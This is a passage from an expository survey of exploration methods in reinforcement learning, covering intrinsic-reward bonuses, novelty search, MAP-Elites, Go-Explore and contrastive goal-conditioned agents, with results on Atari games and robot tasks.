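The target's output is meaningless in itself, but the predictor's error works as a measure of novelty because networks are usually more accurate on inputs like those they have trained on. In a test with handwritten digits, the predictor trained mostly on zeros, plus a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of examples grew.

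### Paying for learning or for options

A prediction error is high both when the agent has something to learn and when there is nothing it could learn. Learning progress rewards the improvement of the prediction instead. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, trace this idea to Schmidhuber in 1991 and list Oudeyer and Kaplan among those who developed it. They write it as

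i = log P_after(s′ | s, a) − log P_before(s′ | s, a)

where the two probabilities come from the agent's model after and before it has trained on the transition. If the model raises the probability of what happened from 25% to 50%, the reward is one bit. The agent can receive this reward only after the model has been updated, which makes it expensive to compute for a large network.

Information gain measures the change in the agent's beliefs about which world it is in:

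i = Σ after(w) × log₂(after(w)/before(w))

summed over the possible worlds w. In Deep Sea, opening the chest for the first time yields one bit about its contents, and opening it again yields nothing. An agent that pursues only the immediate gain may never open it, but Bellemare and colleagues cite a result by Orseau and others that maximising the sum of all future gains does lead to optimal behaviour.

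Empowerment measures how many distinguishable outcomes the agent can bring about. It is the maximum mutual information between the agent's action A and the next state S′:

i = max I(A; S′ | s)

with the maximum taken over all ways of choosing the action. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a grid cell from which four moves lead to four different cells. It has an empowerment of two bits. Every decision in the corridor has two distinguishable outcomes and so is worth one bit, which makes empowerment a constant bonus for each intermediate cell. It doesn't fade as the agent learns, because it depends on what the agent can do next. But it may also keep the agent in a small area that offers many options, as Belikov points out.

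Empowerment is hard to calculate when there are many possible states. A common substitute is to train a model q to predict the action from the states before and after it, and to reward the agent with log q(a | s, s′) − log π(a | s). On average, this reward never exceeds the true empowerment. It is high when the agent varies its actions and each action can be identified from its effect on the state.

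### Montezuma's Revenge

The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* became the standard test for these bonuses. Its first level has 24 rooms with deadly traps, and rewards are hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. Most agents published before 2016 scored close to zero.

Rewards were rare, and agents also had to learn from the few they found. According to Burda and colleagues, an agent that acts at random picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million, so agents that train for hundreds of millions of frames should occasionally do both. Bootstrapped DQN reached the key but did not learn properly from it. Later agents without any special exploration method reliably scored about 2,500.

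With pseudo-counts, Bellemare and colleagues' agent learned to get through 15 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million. In 2018, Burda and colleagues compared RND with plain PPO and with a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation's features. Their final average scores were:

| Game | PPO, no bonus | RND | Next-step prediction error | Average human |
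|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,712 | 1,188 |

RND made a large difference on three of the six games and little or none on the others. Its best run on *Montezuma's Revenge* visited all 24 rooms, completed the first level once and scored 17,500. Even without the game's own rewards, one agent found 21 rooms, and four out of five runs in the best setting reached a score of 6,700 at some point. They didn't keep scoring that high, because picking up the same objects stopped being novel.

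Results also varied widely between runs. Burda and colleagues attribute this to early choices, such as whether the agent leaves the first room to the left or right.

RND rarely completed the level because doing so requires saving keys. The level has four keys and six doors, any key opens any door, and each key works only once. The exit is behind two doors, so the agent has to save two keys and leave easier doors shut, even though opening them earns an immediate reward. That reward is deceptive, like the one in the corridor. The novelty bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh it, and the agent found the right plan only occasionally, by chance. Burda and colleagues conclude that RND handles short-term decisions, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that span the whole level.

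*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari collection. The agent beat the benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames. *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall!* and *Private Eye* took longer, and the last game, *Skiing*, took 78 billion. Unlike the other three, *Skiing* was difficult because the penalty for a missed gate arrives only at the end of the run.

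The benchmark represents reasonable human play, well short of the best possible. The amount of training was also enormous. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) gives Agent57's score on *Alien* as about 3,100 after 1 billion frames and 253,000 after 90 billion. A later agent, MEME, scored about 84,000 after 1 billion frames.

### The noisy television

An agent that seeks prediction errors can get stuck in front of a television showing static. It can never predict the next image, so the reward never ends. Elmoznino and colleagues state the problem exactly for an agent with an ideal model. They measure surprise as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the outcome, and prove that

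expected surprise = information gain + remaining randomness

The last term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew everything about how the environment works. Every toss of a coin known to be fair produces one bit of surprise but no information gain.

Pathak and colleagues address this problem by having the agent predict learned features instead of raw pixels. Their first network is trained only to recognise the agent's actions, so training doesn't push it to encode static or leaves moving in the wind. In VizDoom, they replaced 40% of the image with random noise. The curious agent still learned to find the vest every time, while a version that predicted raw pixels did much worse than it had without the noise.

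That protection is weaker if the randomness affects the agent's own movements. Burda and colleagues ran their games with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, their agent with the next-step prediction bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. It couldn't predict whether its next step would take it through the doorway, and changing rooms alters the whole screen. This explains how an agent with a curiosity bonus could score 400 when one without a bonus scored 2,497. The agent used random features, so the result doesn't test Pathak and colleagues' features directly, but training a network to recognise actions would also encourage it to encode the agent's position.

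RND avoids this trap because its target network always gives the same output for the same observation, and a predictor of the same kind can learn to match that output on both sides of the doorway. Learning progress and information gain also avoid the trap in principle, because there is nothing more to learn about a fair coin.

### When the bonus fades

Any bonus that depends on unfamiliarity shrinks as the agent gains experience. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on *Super Mario Bros.* with curiosity as its only reward. It crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying kept it from seeing new scenes. It never got past a pit 38% of the way through the level, because getting across requires a particular sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. The agent received no reward for an almost successful jump, so it had no sign that the level continued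 past the pit.

The researchers then moved an agent trained on the first level to the third. Without further training, it covered an average distance of 319, but after 1.5 million more training iterations with curiosity as its only reward, the average fell to 97.5. They explain that the agent reached a point it couldn't pass, had already learned to predict everything before it, and kept updating its policy with almost no reward. The agent gradually lost skill and did not recover.

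One remedy is to renew part of the bonus in every episode. Never Give Up, the predecessor of Agent57, uses

i = i_episode × min(max(α, 1), 5)

The first factor compares the current observation with a memory of the same episode, so it drops when the agent lingers and recovers when the next episode starts. The factor α comes from RND and measures novelty over all of training. The multiplier is still 1 when everything has become familiar, so the agent continues to receive a bonus for visiting varied places. In the corridor, the agent would receive this bonus for the four intermediate cells again in every episode, which would give it more time to find the far reward.

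A renewed bonus rewards movement in general, but it doesn't direct the agent back to a promising place it abandoned earlier. Go-Explore does this with an archive of visited states. In random network distillation (RND), the bonus fades because the predictor eventually copies the target well even on new states. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) proposes training the target by self-supervision to address this.

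### When the bonus distorts the policy

A permanent bonus can also mislead the agent. If the far end of the corridor had no reward, turning back at the first decision would be the best policy, with a return of 1. But with b fixed at 0.3, walking past four cells would be worth 1.2, so the agent would give up a guaranteed reward to walk to the unrewarded end.

Burda and colleagues found that once their RND agents had collected all the rewards they could reliably get, the agents often began taking risks, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. These situations stay novel for longer because they are hard to reach and the agents rarely experience them.

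Stopping the novelty return when the agent dies creates another distortion, because the agent may then avoid a risky jump towards an unknown room even though it could try again in the next game. Burda and colleagues therefore let the novelty return continue across games, and agents trained on novelty alone found more rooms. Doing the same with the task reward could teach the agent to collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat, so their agent estimates the two returns separately and adds them.

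Agent57 trains 32 policies together, each with its own bonus weight β and discount factor. At the start of each episode, a separate algorithm chooses one of them according to recent task scores. Agent57 can therefore explore heavily early in training and later switch to a policy with little or no bonus. The final score comes from the policy that does best at the game itself.

This only works if the bonus doesn't harm the other policies through shared parameters. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues built a 15-by-15 room with one coin, where touching the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The best policy for the task goes straight to the coin, while the best policy for novelty avoids it and visits every other cell. When a single network estimated the combined value of both rewards, the task policy increasingly failed as the largest bonus weight grew. Agent57 uses a separate network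 for each kind of reward, and its performance on ten difficult games fell by more than 20% without this separation. In *Surround*, where winning a round cuts exploration short, using separate networks raised the score from that of a random player to nearly the maximum.

### What counts as new

Every novelty bonus depends on which states the agent treats as different, as the count-based agents in hide-and-seek showed. Almost every moment counts as new if the state description is very detailed, but a very coarse description may leave out the object that matters.

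With pseudo-counts, the density model determines which screens count as similar, and Bellemare and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain where this notion of similarity comes from. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) derives pseudo-counts from neural networks, but then the network's training determines which screens are alike. With prediction errors, similarity depends on the features used for prediction. In the VizDoom task that starts 350 steps from the vest, the version that predicted raw pixels never succeeded, even without added noise.

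RND's random target responds more strongly to some differences than to others, even though RND appears to need no such choice. Burda and colleagues had to rescale the observations because the frozen target can't adapt to their range and might otherwise give nearly the same output for all of them. *Self-supervised network distillation* lists the need for suitable starting parameters as a serious drawback. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses inconsistent bonuses by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution. Its analysis assumes that different states have independent distributions, but the paper acknowledges that similar states may have similar distributions when a network estimates them.

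### An alarm and a display

These remedies assume that an agent will explore well if it maximises a well-made bonus. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) tests that assumption by examining what the best policy for each bonus would do, leaving aside whether an agent could learn it.

Their example is a machine with an alarm and a display. The alarm rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. The display responds to buttons with random digits and colours, following a rule the agent already knows. At the start, the agent permanently chooses between two modes. "Inspection" reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns the display off. "Play" leaves the display on but doesn't reveal whether the alarm will ring. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

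Viteri and colleagues compare policies by whether one policy's history can be used to simulate another's. Policy A explores at least as well as policy B if, for any length of B's history and any desired accuracy, some randomised procedure can turn a long enough history from A into a simulated history from B. The probabilities of the simulated histories must match those of B's actual histories to within that accuracy. The same procedure must work in every possible world, so it can't depend on which world is real. If A can simulate B in this sense but B can't simulate A, then A is strictly better.

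By this criterion, inspection is strictly better. An agent that inspected knows the rule, so it can generate the display's output itself and copy the alarm signals from its own record. An agent that played can't determine what the inspection would have shown, because however long the alarm has been silent, it could still sound later or never sound at all. Whatever procedure that agent uses, its error is at least one half in some possible world.

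The best policies for the four kinds of reward behave as follows:

| Reward | Best policies |
|---|---|
| Pseudo-count bonus | Skip inspection for every scoring period of 64 steps or more |
| Surprise | Skip inspection for every discount factor between 0 and 1 |
| Empowerment | Skip inspection, with discounting or as a long-run average |
| Information gain | Inspect for every finite period or discount factor between 0 and 1; all policies tie for the undiscounted total |

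The display attracts count-based agents because it keeps producing varied observations, whereas inspection leaves it blank. It attracts surprise-seeking agents because it is random, and empowerment-seeking agents because their buttons have an effect.

Information gain fails in a much weaker sense. An agent that only listens eventually hears any alarm that rings, and the longer the silence lasts, the more confident it becomes that none will. Over unlimited time, it gains two bits on average, the same as an agent that inspected. The undiscounted total therefore favours neither inspecting nor skipping the inspection. The abstract groups information gain with the other failures, which is correct only because of this tie.

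The paper also proves that such rewards work when the agent has finitely many actions and observations and starts by giving a positive probability to each of finitely many possible worlds. Any strictly better explorer then earns a strictly higher undiscounted total of information gain. The same holds for other rewards that add up to the change in a continuous, strictly convex score of the agent's beliefs. If some policy can imitate every other, the policies with the highest total are exactly those that can. The guarantee extends to some infinite collections of worlds, but not to the one in the alarm example, because the alarm's delay can be arbitrarily long.

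Rewarding an agent for changing its beliefs can favor learning less. In a second example, the agent can learn four unknown bits at once or only three of them one after another. Two rewards based on how far its beliefs move are higher for the three separate steps, while information gain is higher for learning all four bits.

Viteri and colleagues construct a score that always rewards better exploration by their criterion, but no general algorithm can compute it. In a small planning study with 22 sets of worlds, a finite version beat a standard belief-based reward in 18 cases, tied in two and lost in two. An earlier benchmark had produced no wins, and the researchers do not claim that their method is better in general.

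These results concern ideal policies facing an irreversible choice with no task reward. A real agent might try inspection during training before its bonus led it to prefer the display. A bonus can also be useful without producing the best possible explorer, as RND was in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where it only had to get the agent to the next reward.

Information gain does best in this comparison, but it is hard to compute. Elmoznino and colleagues examine a possible shortcut that uses a sequence model trained beforehand on many environments. The model learns a new environment from the history in its input, without updating its parameters. They prove that no reward built from finitely many of the model's predictions equals information gain in every environment where outcomes are random and depend on the previous state. They also propose a reward that compares the model's later predictions with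 and without a given observation. In experiments where an action's effect doesn't depend on the current state, this reward approaches information gain as the sequence gets longer. A fully deterministic task such as the corridor has no randomness left once the environment is known, so for an ideal model the ordinary surprise reward already equals information gain on average.

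## Does it help to ignore the reward or keep an archive of discoveries?

A novelty bonus leaves the task reward in place, so a deceptive reward can still mislead the agent once the bonus has faded. The agent may also forget how to return to a promising place. Novelty search deals with the first problem by ignoring the task reward. Other methods store discoveries in an archive so later attempts can start from them.

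### Selecting for novelty alone

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, combined novelty search with NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm for neural networks. NEAT starts with a population of small networks, copies the highest-scoring ones with random changes, and gradually adds neurons and connections. The score normally measures progress on the task. Novelty search replaces it with a measure of how unusual a network's behaviour is:

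ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the behaviour of the new network, μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar behaviours in the current population and a permanent archive, and dist is a distance that the researcher defines. A behaviour enters the archive if its ρ exceeds a threshold. The program still checks whether a network has solved the task, but uses the result only to stop the search.

The main experiment used a simulated robot in mazes with dead ends that lead close to the goal. One version of NEAT scored each network by how close its robot finished to the goal. The novelty version instead compared the robot's final position with those of other robots. A third version chose at random which networks to copy. Each version had 40 runs per maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

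| Selection by | Easier maze solved | Average evaluations | Harder maze solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Chance | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 |

To solve the harder maze, the robot first has to move well away from the goal. Selecting for closeness to the goal filled the dead ends with robots and did no better than selecting at random. A later passage in the paper lists four successes for closeness in this maze.

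Lehman and Stanley also evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as possible. Over 50 runs, novelty search averaged 4.04 metres, compared with 2.88 for selection by distance. The best single results were 13.7 and 6.8 metres, respectively. More than 40% of the runs that selected for distance ended with a robot that took fewer than four steps.

### Steps that don't resemble the goal

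Lehman and Stanley's explanation is that an objective rewards similarity to the goal, while the steps that lead there may look nothing like it. Their example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart, so you have to push them further in before you can get out. Similarly, almost every walking robot falls over early in the search. Selection by distance favours robots that fall furthest forward and discards one that swings its legs rhythmically but falls sooner, although walking requires that rhythm. Novelty search keeps any new way of falling. Once it has found the simple ones, a robot has to stay upright for longer to do something new.

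*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the more ambitious an objective is, the less informative its gradient. The corridor with forty decisions is an extreme case, because the return does not reflect any progress until the agent reaches the far end.

Suppose each policy for that corridor is a fixed list of forty choices, and the first policy turns back everywhere. The search always copies the policy that has got furthest and reverses one choice at random. On average, one copy in forty gets further than its parent, so the search needs about 1,600 copies to reach the end. Choosing at random at every step would take about a trillion attempts. The best return stays at 1 until the final step and then jumps to 10, so a chart of returns would show a long plateau and a sudden escape even though the search had advanced steadily.

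This works only if the description of behaviour records how far the agent got. If it recorded the return instead, turning back at any of the last 39 decisions would be recorded the same way, because the return is 0 each time. When Lehman and Stanley described behaviour by closeness to the goal in the harder maze, novelty search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs.

### When novelty is too easy to find

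In a large space, novelty search may keep finding new behaviours that have nothing to do with the task. Lehman and Stanley tested this by removing two outer walls from the harder maze, so that robots could drive off into empty space. Novelty search then succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and selection by closeness to the goal in 2, not a significant difference. A robot outside the maze could do something new just by heading in a slightly different direction, without learning to get around walls.

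A long description of behaviour did less harm. With the walls back in place, the researchers recorded the robot's position 200 times per run, which gave 400 numbers to compare, and novelty search solved the maze about as quickly as before. Novelty search seems to depend mainly on a robot having to learn something useful in order to do something new.

Novelty search also doesn't reward agents for improving a solution after they find it. Lehman and Stanley suggest refining its best results with an ordinary objective, or rewarding novelty and performance together.

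Quality-diversity methods keep an archive and try to fill it with the best example of each kind of behaviour. An early version, Lehman and Stanley's novelty search with local competition, compares each solution's performance only with that of similar solutions. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) repeats Lehman and Stanley's analogy that making butterflies compete with bears on speed does not help find the fastest butterfly.

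### MAP-Elites on a grid of nine cells

Mouret and Clune's own method, MAP-Elites, is simpler. The user chooses a measure of performance and a few features of behaviour, then divides each feature into intervals to form a grid. Each cell stores only the best solution found for it, called its "elite".

We can describe the gait of a two-legged walker like the one in POET by its posture and how often it hops. With three levels for each feature, the grid has nine cells. The scores in this example are invented.

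1. Run a few random policies and put each in its cell. Suppose a kneeling walker that never hops scores 120, a kneeling walker that sometimes hops scores 40, and a crouching walker that never hops scores 15.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random, copy its policy and change the copy slightly. Suppose the choice falls on the crouching walker.
3. Run the copy and measure its score and features. It stands upright, never hops and scores only 5.
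4. Store the copy if its cell is empty or if it beats the policy already there. The upright cell is empty, so this walker stays despite having the lowest score of all.
5. Repeat from step 2. A copy of the first kneeling walker scores 110 in the same cell, so the search discards it. A copy of the upright walker sometimes hops and scores 210.

| | Never hops | Sometimes hops | Often hops |
|---|---|---|---|
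| Kneeling | 120 | 40 | empty |
| Crouching | 15 | empty | empty |
| Upright | 5 | 210 | empty |

MAP-Elites reached a score of 210 through two intermediate policies that scored 15 and 5. A search that copied only its highest-scoring policy would have kept refining the kneeling walker.

The fixed grid also limits how much the search can gain from novelty, because once a policy occupies a cell, another can take its place only by scoring higher. This should prevent an endless search for trivial variations, although the search would still waste many evaluations if the grid included a large empty area around a maze.

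Mouret and Clune tested the method on small neural networks that had to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel "retina". The grid sorted the networks by connection cost and by how modular they were. Over 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites filled more cells, and with better networks, than a standard evolutionary algorithm, novelty search with local competition or random sampling. It also found the best single network, even though the standard algorithm searched only for that. The researchers traced the ancestors of four elites and found that they often came from distant parts of the grid. They described the paper as a preliminary draft and planned to redo all the experiments.

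All this takes many evaluations. In *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) propose to reduce the number by using what elites from different cells have in common. The grid also grows quickly as features are added. With ten intervals per feature, two features give 100 cells and six give a million, so the user has to decide in advance which few features matter.

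### A team of chess players

Diversity can also be useful after training, if a system can use several players with different strengths. *Diversifying AI* (2023) studies AZdb, a version of AlphaZero that contains multiple policies. It examines whether these policies play chess differently and whether their diversity helps with puzzles that are hard for AlphaZero.

A team can solve more puzzles when its players succeed on different ones. If ten players each solve 10% of a set of puzzles, and all solve the same ones, the team solves 10%. If their successes are independent, the team solves about 65%, counting every puzzle that at least one player solves. In practice the figure would probably be between the two, because players trained in similar ways tend to share weaknesses. In a real game, the team also has to pick one move, so it benefits only if it can tell which player to trust.

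### Two ways to lose a discovery

Unlike MAP-Elites, which stores policies, Go-Explore stores places the agent has reached and the actions that led there. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues designed Go-Explore to address two failures that they consider the main obstacles to exploration (*First return, then explore*, 2021).

The first is "detachment", in which the algorithm stops returning to a promising area. For example, an agent with a novelty bonus might start in a room that opens onto two long corridors. It explores half of the left corridor, then happens to enter the right one and collects bonuses there. Meanwhile its policy changes, and it forgets how to get through the left corridor. By the time it finishes the right corridor, the bonus in the first half of the left one has run out, so nothing leads the agent back to where the unexplored half begins.

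The second is "derailment", in which an agent's random exploratory actions prevent it from getting back to the place it is trying to explore. In the forty-decision corridor, for example, an epsilon-greedy agent that has learned the way still usually fails to reach the end. Reducing ε would get the agent to the end more often, but it would explore little once there. Go-Explore first returns to a stored state without exploring, and only then starts to explore.

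### Select, return, explore, update

In the basic version for Atari games, Go-Explore shrinks each screen to a small greyscale image. Screens that produce the same image belong to the same cell, and the archive stores one state per cell. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Select a cell from the archive, usually one that earlier rounds have rarely visited.
2. Return to it by loading the saved state of the simulator, much as a player loads a saved game.
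3. Explore from there with up to 100 random actions. Each action repeats the previous one with a probability of 95%, which keeps the agent moving in a consistent direction.
4. Add any new cells to the archive. If the agent has reached a known cell with a higher score or by a shorter route, replace the stored version.

The preprint, *First return, then explore* (2020), makes the chance of selecting a cell proportional to

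W = 1/√(C + 1)

where C is the number of exploration rounds that have visited the cell. A cell with C = 0 is ten times as likely to be chosen as one with C = 99. The formula resembles the count-based novelty bonus, but it determines where the next attempt starts instead of adding to the agent's reward. It therefore works at once, without waiting for a policy to learn from it. In fact this phase uses no trained policy at all.

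The size of the small images matters. If they keep too much detail, nearly every screen forms its own cell, and if they keep too little, different places merge. Go-Explore regularly tries several sizes and numbers of grey levels on a sample of recent screens and picks the setting with the highest value of

H / √(|n/T − 1| + 1)

Here n is the number of cells the setting produces, T is the target number of cells, equal to 12.5% of the sample size, and H measures how evenly the screens are spread over the cells, with a maximum of 1. For a sample of 10,000 screens, T is 1,250. A setting that spreads the screens evenly over 5,000 cells scores half as much as one that spreads them evenly over 1,250.

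If Go-Explore always returned to the furthest cell it had reached in the forty-decision corridor and then chose at even odds, it would need only 80 random decisions on average to reach the far end. This is because a wrong choice would waste one decision instead of erasing all its progress.

### From a recording to a policy

Go-Explore's exploration phase produces fixed lists of actions that earn high scores. A list fails if the game responds even slightly differently, so in a second phase a network learns from these lists while the game randomly repeats some of the network's actions.

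For this, Ecoffet and colleagues adapted an existing method called the backward algorithm. It starts the agent near the end of a recording, close to the remaining reward, and moves the starting point earlier as the agent learns to match the recording's score. The agent learns the last part of the route first, as in Reddy's model of the maze, but it doesn't have to reach the goal by chance.

They trained policies this way for eleven games that were either known for difficult exploration or still beyond earlier agents. These are the average scores for six of them:

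| Game | Average human | Best earlier agent | Recording | Final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,351 | 3,906 | 13,385 | 7,588 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 11,618 | 24,758 | 43,791 |
| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 0 | 6,945 | 6,954 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 26,364 | 60,529 | 95,756 |
| Skiing | −4,337 | −10,386 | −4,242 | −3,660 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 1,916 | 3,074 | 2,281 |

The final policy beat the average human in all eleven games. It often beat the recordings too, partly because it learned from ten of them per game. The column of earlier agents leaves out Agent57 because it was tested without randomly repeated actions. Go-Explore processed about 30 billion frames, a similar number to other large systems of the time. Its exploration phase also found recordings with better-than-human scores in all 55 games tested, but turning these into reliable policies took too much computation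 to do for every game.

A simulated robot arm provides a closer comparison with novelty bonuses. The arm was rewarded only when it picked up an object and put it on a particular shelf. Plain PPO found no reward in a billion frames. PPO with a count-based bonus found none in two billion and never learned to grasp the object reliably. Go-Explore's exploration phase ran for only 20 million frames and found successful routes for all four shelves. In 99% of 200 runs, the second phase turned these routes into a reliable policy. A better description of the state can't explain the difference, because Go-Explore and PPO with the bonus used the same cells. But Go-Explore also had the advantage of loading saved states, and PPO didn't.

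### Without saved games

A real robot can't jump back to an earlier state. In Science Media Center's *KI bricht Rekorde in Atari-Spielen* (2021), a collection of expert comments, the robotics researcher Jan Peters objects that Go-Explore needs either a good simulator or an unaffordable number of trials on the same real machine. He adds that robotics problems are usually easy to solve with a good simulator and a clear task description. PPO's failure with the simulated arm suggests that some remain hard even then, at least for standard reinforcement learning.

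Ecoffet and colleagues address the first point with a version in which the agent travels back to a stored cell. It trains a goal-conditioned policy, a network that takes a target cell as part of its input and chooses actions to reach it. Distant targets are too difficult, so the agent follows the stored route cell by cell. It gets a reward of 1 for each cell it reaches along the route and 3 for the last one. If it makes no progress for a while, the program gradually makes its actions more random. Once it reaches the last cell, it explores either by acting at random or by giving its policy new targets.

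This version averaged 97,728 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* and 20,093 on *Pitfall!*, far above the earlier agents and the average human. Loading saved states is therefore not essential. Exploring with the policy eventually found more than four times as many new cells as taking random actions, because an agent that has learned to get past one kind of obstacle can reuse that skill elsewhere. However, these runs took around ten billion frames, so the number of trials remains a problem.

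### Who decides what counts as a place

Claus Horn, another expert quoted by Science Media Center, thinks success in other applications depends mainly on how well a system can compress its states. The small greyscale images require no knowledge of a particular game, but they work only if important differences are visible on the screen.

Ecoffet and colleagues also tried cells designed by hand. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, each cell recorded the level, the room, the agent's position and the keys it held. The final policy's average score rose from 43,791 to over 1.7 million, above the human world record of 1.2 million. On *Pitfall!*, similar cells without the keys raised the average score from 6,954 to 102,571, close to the maximum of 112,000.

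RND rarely saved enough keys to finish the first level, and these cells address that problem. An agent that has saved two keys is in a different cell from one that has spent them, so the archive keeps both, even if spending the keys earned more points. The selection rule for this game also gave extra weight to the cell with the most keys at each location. People thus supplied part of the solution, but not all of it, because a count-based agent with the same description of the state scored only 12,240 in an earlier study.

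None of these Atari experiments addressed both objections at once. The version that walks back used hand-designed cells, while the version with automatic cells loaded saved states. Ecoffet and colleagues name learned cells as a key direction for future work.

### Letting a language model run the archive

*Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024) uses a large pretrained model, such as a language model, to make these decisions. The prompt describes the environment and lists the stored states by number. The model picks the most promising state, chooses actions from there, and judges whether each state it reaches is "interestingly new" and belongs in the archive. The program limits how many times the model can choose a state to explore from.

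This removes the need to design cells and selection weights for each task. The model can use its knowledge of what keys are for to select a room with a key, while a formula based on visits would score that room the same as any other rarely visited one. The approach still relies on built-in knowledge, but that knowledge now comes from the model's training data, so it should work best in environments that resemble things people have written about.

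The playbook in the 2026 hide-and-seek experiment with GPT-6 Astra was a similar archive, but it stored written lessons instead of states to return to.

The original Go-Explore stores every new cell, however unpromising it looks, and MAP-Elites kept the upright walker that scored 5. If a language model decides what to keep, it might reject such a state as uninteresting, and the search could then no longer return to it.

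## Can agents explore without an exploration bonus?

An agent can learn to explore without additions to ordinary training such as novelty bonuses and archives. This happens in contrastive reinforcement learning, where an agent learns which states tend to follow which. It also happens when an agent with a memory trains on many tasks and gets more reward by first finding out how each one works.

### Learning which states lead where

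*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 paper, introduced the first method. The agent has a goal-conditioned policy, like the one that took Go-Explore back to its stored cells, and a record of past episodes. One network turns a state and an action into a list of numbers, φ(s,a). Another turns a possible later state g into a list of the same length, ψ(g). The inner product φ(s,a)·ψ(g), which multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, is a score for how likely g is to follow. Training repeats four steps:

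1. Draw a state and an action from a recorded episode.
2. Pick a later state from the same episode as the correct answer. The gap is random and averages 100 steps if γ is 0.99.
3. Add later states from other episodes as wrong answers.
4. Adjust both networks to increase

log [exp(φ(s,a)·ψ(correct)) / Σ exp(φ(s,a)·ψ(candidate))]

where the sum covers the correct answer and the wrong ones. After ideal training, the score is

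φ(s,a)·ψ(g) = log p(g | s,a) − log p(g)

Here p(g | s,a) is the probability that the agent will be in g later, with distant times discounted, and p(g) is the same probability averaged over all recorded data. If g follows this action eight times as often as it follows an average one, the score is ln 8, or about 2.1. States that lead to one another therefore end up close together in the learned representation. The policy learns to choose actions with a high score for its goal, without using a reward.

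Failed episodes are useful too, because they show which states follow which. In the forty-decision corridor, an attempt that ends halfway teaches a contrastive agent how to get from one visited cell to another. But the far end doesn't appear in the data until the agent reaches it, so the agent's score for the far end should be meaningless until then.

### One distant goal

In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) expected exploration without a bonus to be a serious problem. Earlier work had collected data by telling the agent to reach a range of goals, from easy to hard. Liu and colleagues told it to reach the same hard goal in every episode and gave it no rewards, demonstrations or intermediate goals. According to the published version, the agent still trains on many goals during policy updates, taken from later states in its own recorded episodes.

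In three of the four tasks, a simulated robot arm had to put a block in a bin, a lid on a box or a peg in a hole. The fourth task was a spiral maze. Random actions never solved any of the arm tasks in 600,000 episodes per task, or the maze in 400,000. The contrastive agent first succeeded after an average of 9,329 episodes with the block, 3,197 with the lid, 15,895 with the peg and 11,724 in the maze.

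The paper plots success rates over training rather than stating final percentages. In all four tasks they were considerably higher than those of the same algorithm with a human-designed range of goals. The other baselines were:

- SAC, a standard method for continuous actions, with a reward only near the goal
- SAC with hindsight relabelling, which treats states the agent happened to reach as if they had been its goals
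- SAC with a detailed reward for partial progress
- RIS, which predicts intermediate goals halfway to the final one

These rarely reached the goal at all, except for RIS in the maze.

Before its first success, the agent learned to move its hand, then to nudge and slide the object, and then to pick it up. It also did things that didn't lead directly to the goal, such as punching the lid so it flipped over. All five runs solved the arm tasks, but in different ways. One run learned to push the block against the wall of its bin and flick it across, while another learned to lift it and drop it gently.

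A chart of successes would show thousands of episodes at zero and then a rise, even though the agent was acquiring skills throughout. Liu and colleagues identified the skills by watching saved versions of the agent, so they report the order in which the skills appeared but not how quickly each one did.

The agent did have ordinary sources of randomness. It began with 10,000 random steps, and its policy received an entropy bonus whose weight adjusted automatically. Neither explains the result, since random actions never reached the goals and SAC also uses an entropy bonus. The paper did not explain what else drove the exploration.

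### Similarity as a changing reward

An explanation came in October 2025 from Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. It starts from the similarity between a state and the goal, ψ(s)·ψ(g). Suppose training has made φ(s,a) equal to the average of ψ over the states that follow. Then

φ(s,a)·ψ(g) = average of ψ(s′)·ψ(g) over later states s′

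Since this average gives less weight to states further in the future, it is proportional to a discounted sum of similarities. An agent that maximises the score behaves as if each state gave a reward equal to its similarity to the goal. This reward exists even when the agent has no information about where the goal is.

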